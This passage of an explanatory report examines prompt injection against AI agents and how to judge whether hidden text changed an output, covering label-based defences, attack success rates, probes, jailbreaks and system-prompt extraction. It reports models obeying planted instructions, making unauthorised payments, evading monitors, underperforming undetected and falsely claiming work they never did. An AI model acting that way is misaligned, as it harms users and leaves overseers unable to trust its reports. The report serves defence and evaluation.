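where each difference counts as positive. If 4 per cent of runs fail to finish with either version, the probability of a protected payment can differ by at most 4 percentage points. Hostile text can still prevent payments by causing more runs to stop. But if the clean version always finishes, it follows from the theorem that hostile text cannot make any trusted result more likely.

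CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. For example, when a program inserts an untrusted value into a piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. If a program fails, CaMeL retries with fresh labels, although the new attempt may depend on error messages from the old one. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

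The proof for the LLMbda calculus rules out such gaps in the software that runs the agent. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put a check before every sensitive action. The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, so it does not fully cover an agent's interactions with outside services.

### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to labels is that they spread. A model can draw on anything in its input, so the software has to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. Once an agent reads one e-mail from a stranger, all its later decisions are labeled untrusted and the policy blocks every protected action.

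Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and without any attacks.

| Tasks completed | No labels or policies | Labels and policies, planner reads everything | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the loss because the planner does not read the untrusted text and so keeps its trusted label. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many of the tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble working with stored names. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68 per cent of these tasks.

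By the researchers' own count, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were switched on. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. Across the systems they tested, they rejected some recorded successes because the attack had changed only some text and not the agent's actions. Someone who relies on that text would still consider the attack a success.

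The labels also made the test easier than real use, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company does not know which fields future attacks will target, so it has to work out who could write to each one. If it trusts a field that an attacker can change, the guarantee fails.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. It completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks with its policies on, and 67 or 71 per cent, depending on the model, with them off. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% interval for the lower figure is wide, from about 11 to 64 per cent. The researchers were also comparing CaMeL with their own agent.

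No attack succeeded in the completed runs with CaMeL's policies. Without the policies, only 1 of 240 attacks worked with one model and 4 of 382 with the other, so most of the protection in this test came from writing the program before reading the untrusted data. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the program for the user's task would never include the tool or file that the attacker needed.

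### Ways to keep labels from spreading

Labelling individual fields helps because a single record often contains both trusted and untrusted data. In a list of bank transactions, the amounts and dates may be trusted while FIDES hides the subject lines. The instruction to pay 51.0, planted in a subject line, would then never reach the planner. The banking agent could still pay the right amount if it can recognise the Spotify payments from other fields.

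The LLMbda calculus also lets an agent read an e-mail in a temporary copy of its conversation and then discard the copy. The main conversation stays trusted as long as the untrusted result does not enter it.

Another approach is to measure which parts of the input influenced an answer, as leave-one-out does, and pass on only the labels of those parts. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the influential messages and then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. Influence scores can miss hostile text, but the model cannot follow instructions in text that is left out when it writes the new answer. The omitted text might still have affected which messages were chosen.

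A developer can also make exceptions by marking certain untrusted data as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Their agent, Randori, chooses what to endorse when it plans a task, before it reads any untrusted data. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking runs with endorsement and 62.5 per cent without.

With endorsement, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three models. Both times, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Endorsing the file means accepting whatever payee and amount it contains. The theorem still guarantees secrecy in such a case, but it no longer guarantees that hostile text can't change the payment.

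### Protected does not mean true

If ten independent websites make the same mistake, RobustRAG will return a false answer by unanimous vote. Its certified accuracy measures correctness only on test questions whose answers the researchers already knew. A trusted label shows, within the limits of the proof, that no untrusted text influenced a result, but the model may still have misread a trusted document.

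Labels help least with the purchasing manager's original task. The supplier's report is untrusted because she does not know who changed it, so any summary of it is untrusted too. The recall notice and the hidden instruction are in the same file, so a label for the whole file cannot separate them. FIDES could ensure that the summary goes to the right colleague and that reading the report does not trigger an order, but not that the summary mentions the recall.

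## What attack tests, detectors and the model's own account show

The purchasing manager's assistant may have none of these protections, and she may be unable to run it again. She can still look up how often its model obeyed hidden instructions in tests, put the supplier's report through a detector, and ask the assistant whether the hidden text influenced it. These checks are quicker than repeating the run, but none of them compares her summary with the one the assistant would have produced from the report without the hidden text.

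### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, but not all developers calculate them the same way. Suppose testers attack an agent ten times in each of ten scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each of five scenarios. The rate is then 5 per cent per attempt and 50 per cent per scenario. VentureBeat, a technology news site, calls the rate per scenario the harder measure.

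Gray Swan tests AI systems for weaknesses and provides figures for models from several developers. It also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, report on a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's arenas of early 2026. These attacks try to make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. The score is the estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

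Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for an earlier group of models. Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's first results.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Schneier on Security | OpenAI | Gray Swan's tracker, iAfrica |
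|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | – | – | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in one column and 27.0 per cent in another, although in both cases Gray Swan supplied the benchmark and the attackers had 15 attempts. A difference of a few points between columns therefore means little, and the table doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon resists attacks better than Claude Opus 5. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

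According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and decides their conclusions. It has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose model did worst on the tracker.

How well a model resists attacks can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

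Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that in a test of browser agents with reasoning switched on, attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The manager should therefore look for a test of the product she uses, with the same safeguards and a similar task, because a success rate from a coding test of the model without safeguards is weak evidence about summaries of annual reports.

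### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 attempts against an assistant and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a real example, in which no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. By the same calculation, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

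The limit applies only to attacks and tasks like those in the test. The 200 failed attacks on Opus 4.6 in the coding environment would put the attack success rate there below 1.5 per cent, but the rate on the graphical interface was 17.8 per cent.

### When the attacker tries again

A low rate per attempt can add up. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

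1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Real attempts are usually not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan test results for that older model that show how real attempts differ from independent ones.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

(The 63 per cent in the last row is unrelated to the 63 per cent calculated above.) The gap arises partly because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Making 100 attempts in every scenario would then still succeed in only 1 per cent of them. If each scenario has a fixed success rate, an average of 1 per cent per attempt is therefore compatible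 with success in anywhere from 1 to 63 per cent of scenarios after 100 attempts.

### An attacker who adapts

Both calculations assume that later attempts come from the same pool as the tested ones. That assumption fails if the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and design the attack to defeat it. The supplier could buy access to the same assistant, try 50 wordings in private and put only the most effective one into the annual report. That wording's success rate could be far above 1 per cent, even though the testers' 300 attempts all failed. An attacker who sees the assistant's replies can also use them to improve the next attempt. The success rate then rises from one attempt to the next, and the chance that at least one succeeds can exceed 63 per cent.

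*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could defeat most of the published defences it examined, including many that had seemed nearly unbreakable in their developers' own tests.

Some developers now include adaptive attackers in their tests. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran with Anthropic's improved safeguards, 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic says even a rate of 1 per cent "represents meaningful risk".

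GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded with 0.21 per cent of its indirect injections against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77 per cent against an earlier model. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and a model may do better against the kind of attacker it was trained against. At 0.21 per cent per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan's attacks reached a success rate of 8.5 per cent.

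OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with attackers that it had kept out of training. These attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts would give, but it still depends on how good the attackers were.

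### Instructions that stay close to the task

Test designers also have to choose the attacker's goal, which affects the result as much as the wording of the attack. Gong and colleagues, whose test of summaries the first section describes, made the same comparison with seven models on a wider range of tasks. They compared instructions that asked for an error or something harmful with a baseline of instructions unrelated to the user's request. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts worked.

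On language tasks, attacks that asked for an error succeeded more often than baseline attacks with every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For attacks that asked for a harmful answer, the increase over the baseline was 1.7 to 17.3 points. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, obeyed 3.2 per cent of baseline attacks, 36.7 per cent of those that asked for an error and 18.4 per cent of those that asked for something harmful.

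The program that wrote these attacks had seen the user's request, the documents and a correct answer, so it knew more than many attackers would. But the researchers fixed the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model. The models' robustness ranking also changed with the attacker's goal, so a buyer who picks the top assistant on one list may not get the one that best resists subtle errors.

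The instruction to leave the recall out of the valve summary is one of the attacks that stay close to the task. The supplier does not know the manager's exact request, but can guess that buyers will ask for summaries. The manager would learn almost nothing about how the model handles this instruction from a test in which it refused 300 times to print an unrelated word.

### Rare successes and the cause of one result

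Suppose the manager does find a relevant test, and it shows that hidden instructions of this kind take control in only 2 per cent of runs. She cannot conclude from that figure alone that the instruction was probably not the cause of what happened in her case, because that also depends on p0, which an attack success rate does not include.

Take an agent that has paid a stranger, as a hidden instruction demanded. Without the instruction, it would do so in perhaps 0.1 per cent of runs. If the instruction takes control in 2 per cent of runs and has no effect in the others, then

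p1 = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

and the probability of necessity is about 0.020 / 0.021 = 0.95. The attack rarely works, but hardly anything else would have produced this payment.

If the assistant overlooks the recall in 30 per cent of clean runs, the same 2 per cent gives a p1 of 0.314. The probability of necessity is then 0.014 / 0.314, or about 0.045, so the omission was almost certainly an ordinary error.

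Even for payments, p0 is not always close to zero. OpenAI had agents work in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records, which made mistakes likely. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8 per cent, or 4.3 per cent when it had OpenAI's default rules on asking for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 38.0 and 7.4 per cent. These tasks are harder than ordinary work, so the rates in daily use should be lower, but an investigator still cannot assume that an unauthorised payment was caused by an attack.

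### When a detector raises an alarm

A detector is a program that flags a document or tool result if it seems to contain hostile text. How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common such text is. Suppose 1 per cent of documents are hostile, about the share of CVs with hidden text in the study of real applications, and the detector flags 95 per cent of the hostile documents and 2 per cent of the clean ones.

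Of 10,000 documents, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 clean documents. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the detector's error rates, gives the probability that a flagged document is hostile:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 95 / 293 = 0.32

About two in three alarms are false, although the detector classifies 98 per cent of all documents correctly. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate.

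| Share of documents that are hostile | Probability that a flagged document is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

An alarm about a file from an anonymous website is therefore more likely to be correct than the same alarm about a colleague's meeting minutes. If 1 per cent of documents contain attacks, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent of clean documents to about 0.1 per cent for 90 per cent of alarms to be correct.

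In the example, only 5 of the 9,707 documents that raised no alarm are hostile, or about 0.05 per cent. This is reassuring if attackers do not know the detector, but if they can test their text against it first, it may miss far more than 5 per cent of what they send.

People can often check an alarm by reading the flagged passage, but even a real injection may not have changed the output. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, described below, agents carried out the attacker's task in 9 to 30 per cent of runs with the main type of attack. If the same rates held for the documents in the example, the probability that a flagged document led to a successful attack would be about 3 to 10 per cent.

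### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Some detectors use the long lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what it has read so far. One such detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the numbers anyway, so companies can use them to screen everything an agent reads and send only the suspicious cases to a slower check. Anthropic uses probes this way in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

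Kale and Vishwanath examined whether such probes detect injections. Researchers usually train the probes on runs in which an agent encounters an attack, labeling the moments just after the agent reads the injection as dangerous and all other moments in those runs as harmless. But in AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplies these runs, injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool results longer, so a probe can succeed by learning how far into the conversation each moment occurs.

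To test this, the researchers built a detector that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, not their content. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector scored 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores.

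The researchers then tested probes on harmless cases that resembled attacks. These included clean twins (the same moment in a clean run of the same task) and look-alikes (harmless notices in the format of the attack). The researchers also retrained the probes with both among the harmless examples. The table shows the median percentage of cases the probes flagged across six open models. Only the first row should have a high figure.

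| What the agent had just read | Familiar applications: standard, retrained | New applications: standard, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's request as plain text | 98, 96 | 95, 58 |
| The same content without an injection (clean twin) | 80, 17 | 70, 6 |
| A harmless notice in the attack's format (look-alike) | 98, 11 | 94, 10 |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90, 33 | 82, 15 |

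The standard probe flagged 98 per cent of plain-text attacks and 80 per cent of their clean twins. In such cases, an alarm is only about 1.2 times as likely with an attack as without one, so it would raise a 1 per cent probability of attack to 1.2 per cent. For the retrained probe in familiar applications, the same calculation gives 5.4 per cent. A stricter threshold helps. When the researchers set it so that the retrained probe flagged 1 per cent of normal tool results in the applications used for training, the probe still caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications.

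Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the better training examples. The same type of classifier, trained on the usual examples, still flagged 59 per cent of clean twins and 95 per cent of look-alikes. In new applications, the retrained probe missed many plain-text attacks at its default setting, so a company would have to test it in its own product. AgentDojo uses the same attacker's account throughout each application, which may have made some attacks easy to recognise. The researchers did not test attackers who try to deceive the probe.

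### Exposure to an injection and obedience to it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect when an agent's latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent then obeys it. The probes used the model's internal activity from before it wrote the first token of its response. On eight open models, they reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and standing instructions they had not been trained on.

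Kale and Vishwanath followed the same procedure for their standard probe, so these scores probably reflect some of the same shortcuts. Testing on new tasks does not remove the problem if injections arrive at similar points in them. Still, in familiar applications the standard probes scored attacks higher than their clean twins 87 per cent of the time, so they do detect something of the injection itself.

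In another experiment, Dong and colleagues had a model rewrite injections repeatedly and kept those that made the agent obey. Probes on two of the agents still detected exposure to these injections, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. So a model's internal activity can contain a clear sign of an injection while the model follows it. A strong alarm from such a probe does not show whether the model resisted or obeyed.

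Dong and colleagues also used the probe as a defence. When the probe detected an injection, the software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. The models mostly acted on the warning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, it reduced attack success from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 to 0 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

Watching what agents do can also show whether they followed instructions or only saw them. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found the board in at least 97.5 per cent of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent and followed its instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. A detector that recorded only whether the agent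 had read the board would have given nearly the same result for both models.

### Whether stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text always included whatever had influenced the answer, the manager could find it by reading. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one version, the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and in another, the answer appeared in data attached to the question.

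The researchers selected the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint. They then checked whether the model's use of the hint appeared in its reasoning, and adjusted for answers that would have switched by chance. On average, the hint was mentioned in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

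Both models are now old, and a hint is not the same as an attack, but newer evidence does not suggest that the problem has gone away. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But an attacker who hides instructions in a document could also include one not to mention them.

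The omission need not be deliberate. Dong and colleagues found that models often failed to discuss the risk of an injection in their reasoning, even though probes could detect that they had been exposed to one. Jia and colleagues describe an agent that changed a password but had not mentioned doing so halfway through its reasoning, which may be a similar case.

Models also give false accounts of their own actions. OpenAI set coding tasks designed to tempt models into claiming work they had not done, such as a check they had never run. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements of this kind four times as often as Astra. When a task required a search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra did. An investigator should therefore use the log of tool calls, not the agent's closing message, to establish what an agent did.

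### What a denial is worth

If the manager later asks the assistant whether hidden text influenced its recommendation, the assistant writes a new answer based on the conversation so far. It cannot look up what the probabilities or random draws would have been with the clean version. The hidden text may also still be in the input, so it could influence the assistant's reply even if that reply denies any influence.

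The hint experiments give a rough idea of how little silence proves. Suppose the manager puts the probability that the instruction caused the recommendation at two in three. Assume that the model mentions an influence 25 per cent of the time when there was one and never when there was none. If its reasoning does not mention the instruction, then

(0.67 × 0.75) / (0.67 × 0.75 + 0.33 × 1) = 0.60

The silence reduces the probability from 67 to 60 per cent. With DeepSeek R1's rate of 39 per cent, the probability would fall to 55 per cent. If the hidden text also told the model not to mention it, and the model always complied, silence would be equally likely in both cases and the probability would stay at 67 per cent. These experiments measured what models left out of their reasoning, and a denial in reply to a question may be stronger or weaker evidence than silence.

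An admission is stronger evidence if the model seldom names influences that did not affect its answer. The model may still agree with a leading question, so the manager should ask which parts of the report supported the recommendation before she mentions the hidden text. She can check the supplier's delivery times if the assistant quotes them. If it quotes a sentence she cannot see on the page, she has found the passage to remove when someone can run the assistant again.

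A model's warning about hidden text is useful in the same way, but the model can still follow the hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4 often did both when it reviewed medical papers.

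## Whether the content is right, however it was produced

Even if the hidden text had no effect on the purchasing manager's summary, she needs evidence that the content is right. Jailbroken answers are a useful place to start, because the prompt clearly changed the output and researchers have measured how often they are correct.

### The jailbreak tax

Few people can tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work, and testers usually have no unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They used multiple-choice biology questions, school maths problems and harder competition maths problems. They gave some models a standing instruction to refuse the topic and trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku,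 they reworded maths problems to mention weapons or crime, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the unrestricted model's accuracy. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. If baseline accuracy is 0.90 and jailbroken accuracy is 0.60, the tax is 0.30 / 0.90, or 33 per cent.

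The tax ranged from almost nothing to just over 90 per cent, depending on the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 per cent of the school maths problems, so a tax of 91 per cent reduced that to about 8 per cent. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks obtained answers to more than 99 per cent of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. To rule out the strange wording as the cause, the researchers wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

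A jailbroken answer can be detailed and still wrong. In one problem about a worker's pay in goods, the model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms when the goods were legal. In the version about drug trafficking, the jailbroken model explained its steps at length but gave the wrong answer, 7.

For most jailbreaks, the jailbreak tax was similarly high on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It did not consistently rise with the difficulty of the problems. Accuracy returned to normal when the researchers simply cancelled the standing instruction to refuse, so the refusals themselves were not the cause.

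The formula compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the answered ones, so it can understate the tax when a jailbreak mostly gets answers to easy questions. One jailbreak got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions.

### Newer models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreaks. The average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

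| Questions | Haiku 4.5: normal, jailbroken (tax) | Opus 4.5: normal, jailbroken (tax) | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: normal, jailbroken (tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% (39%) | 83.3%, 68.5% (18%) | 92.4%, 87.3% (6%) |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2%, 55.1% (33%) | 88.5%, 82.4% (7%) | 89.9%, 87.8% (2%) |
| Virology | 47.9%, 32.7% (32%) | 71.9%, 63.8% (11%) | 71.9%, 67.4% (6%) |
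| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% (30%) | 68.5%, 64.5% (6%) | 66.7%, 66.7% (0%) |
| DNA cloning | 57.6%, 39.7% (31%) | 75.8%, 62.7% (17%) | 97.0%, 73.2% (25%) |

On laboratory protocols, jailbreaks did not lower Opus 4.6's average accuracy, but a third of its answers were wrong with or without a jailbreak. Answers can therefore be unreliable even when the jailbreak tax (the accuracy lost to jailbreaking) is low.

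The two studies used different model families, jailbreaks and questions, so each study's findings could hold for the models it tested. In the newer study, weaker models often failed to understand the altered question, which explains part of their larger loss. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only Anthropic's models. They expect other models to follow the same trend, but have not shown it.

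Jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more on tasks that require more reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on single questions. The researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to the agent themselves, and a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

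These results matter to anyone who uses jailbroken answers to judge what a model can do. Suppose a tester measures a jailbroken accuracy of 0.60. The unrestricted accuracy is

jailbroken accuracy / (1 − tax)

This comes to 0.60 / 0.669 = 0.90 with Haiku 4.5's average tax, and 0.60 / 0.923 = 0.65 with Opus 4.6's. The tester therefore has to measure the tax for the same model and jailbreak, on harmless questions of a similar kind. Even then, the tax on dangerous questions might differ. A better solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse, and Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable. The strongest jailbreak in their tests reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent.

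### Is a revealed system prompt genuine?

Users sometimes get a chatbot to output what looks like its system prompt and then have to decide whether the text is genuine. Suppose a shop's chatbot states that it may refund up to 40 euros without a manager's approval. If the model made this up, it would probably give a different sum in a new conversation. If it gives the same sum in five separate conversations, the figure is more likely to come from the prompt. Five repetitions within one conversation are much weaker evidence, because the model can copy its earlier answer.

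Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of agreement as their test in *Just Ask*. They extracted each prompt several times, both by repeating one method and by using different ones, and measured how similar the results were in meaning. In one case they could also check the result against the real text, because someone had recovered the prompt of a component of Claude Code, a programming assistant, from its published software. The wording differed, but the similarity was 0.94 out of 1. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes a related method, in which a classifier estimates whether an extraction is genuine from other extractions of the same prompt.

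However, a model may invent the same text every time. All 41 models in the main test of *Just Ask* reached the required level of agreement, yet 11 of them (26.8 per cent) named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own prompt, so these models had probably picked up the name in training. General rules such as "be helpful" are also weak evidence, since a model could produce them without any system prompt. An unusual detail, such as the 40-euro limit, is more convincing.

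A genuine extraction may also be incomplete. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) gives examples of one extraction that contained the whole prompt and another that contained only 22 per cent of the tokens, because the model had started on the task and replied with a request for the missing text. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested 150 prompts and found that extractions were less faithful for longer, more structured prompts. Five matching reports of the refund limit therefore don't show that the chatbot has revealed its other rules correctly, and a customer who wants to know the shop's refund policy would do better to ask the shop.

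### Checks that the attacker cannot influence

A programmer can check code by running it on inputs for which she knows the right result. She should choose these tests herself, because an assistant that has read hostile text might write tests that its own faulty code passes. She should also run the code on an isolated machine. Passing the tests does not show that the code does nothing else. Dziemian and colleagues describe an attacker directing a coding agent to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, when the user has asked it to fix a bug. An agent could do both, and the code would then pass every test for the bug.

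For mathematics, a reader can have Lean check a formal proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of what the assistant had read. The reader still has to check that the theorem is the one she asked for, because the assistant may have proved an easier one.

Anyone checking a fact needs a source outside the attacker's control. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) discusses attacks that get an agent to accept a false premise, such as that a web page belongs to a bank. An agent could check the premise against the page's code, its appearance on screen and the description it provides for screen readers, but the page's author may control all three. If each check failed 10 per cent of the time, all three would fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time, but this holds only if the failures are independent. The paper's approach relies instead on the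 user's instruction, the browser's record of where the page came from, and lists of approved sites kept outside the page.

The manager faces the same problem if she wants to phone the valve supplier to confirm a change of bank account. Whoever altered the report could have altered the phone number in it too, so she should use the number from an earlier contract. To find out about recalls, she could ask other customers or look for a public register.

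### Changing the question

Testers often have no correct answer to check an output against. Terragni (2026) says in *From Untestable to Testable* that this is now common because companies use ready-made models and no longer need to collect labelled examples for training. Metamorphic testing can help. The tester changes the input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, or change it in a known way, and compares the two outputs. For example, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests replacing a word in a review with a synonym, which should not turn a positive review into a negative one.

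The manager could ask the assistant whether supplier A or supplier B has the better safety record, then ask again with the names in the opposite order. If it picks A the first time and B the second, at least one answer is wrong. She can tell this without finding out whether chance, the order of the names or a hidden instruction changed the answer.

Testers can automate such comparisons. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that was used to apply 36 kinds of change to questions from four benchmarks. But a mismatch is not always an error, because a small change of wording can alter the meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 mismatches, of which only about 60 per cent were real faults. It also reports that tests with known answers find more faults.

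Consistent answers are weak evidence that the assistant is right, because it may overlook the footnote or follow the hidden instruction every time. The manager can learn more by adding an invented recall to a footnote in a copy of the report and asking for several new summaries. If they omit the invented recall too, she knows that a summary that mentions no recalls is not evidence that there were none. She can run this test without knowing whether the report contains a real recall.

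### A second model reading the same document

The manager could also give the report to a second assistant. Suppose hidden instructions fool each assistant 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases. If the same instructions fool both, both are wrong in 30 per cent of cases, and the second assistant catches none of the first one's errors.

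Measured overlap can be much closer to the worst case. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites and planted text that urged them to click a button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 80 of 630 cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 128. Both clicked in about 72 cases, compared with the 16 or so expected if their errors were independent. The table gives the overlap for several pairs.

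| Model that an attack fooled | Second model | Attacks that also fooled the second model | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-5 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | 26% | 13% |

A more robust second model can still help. GPT-5 resisted about three quarters of the attacks that fooled DeepSeek-R1. But attacks that fooled GPT-5 usually fooled the weaker models too, so those models would have been poor checks on its work.

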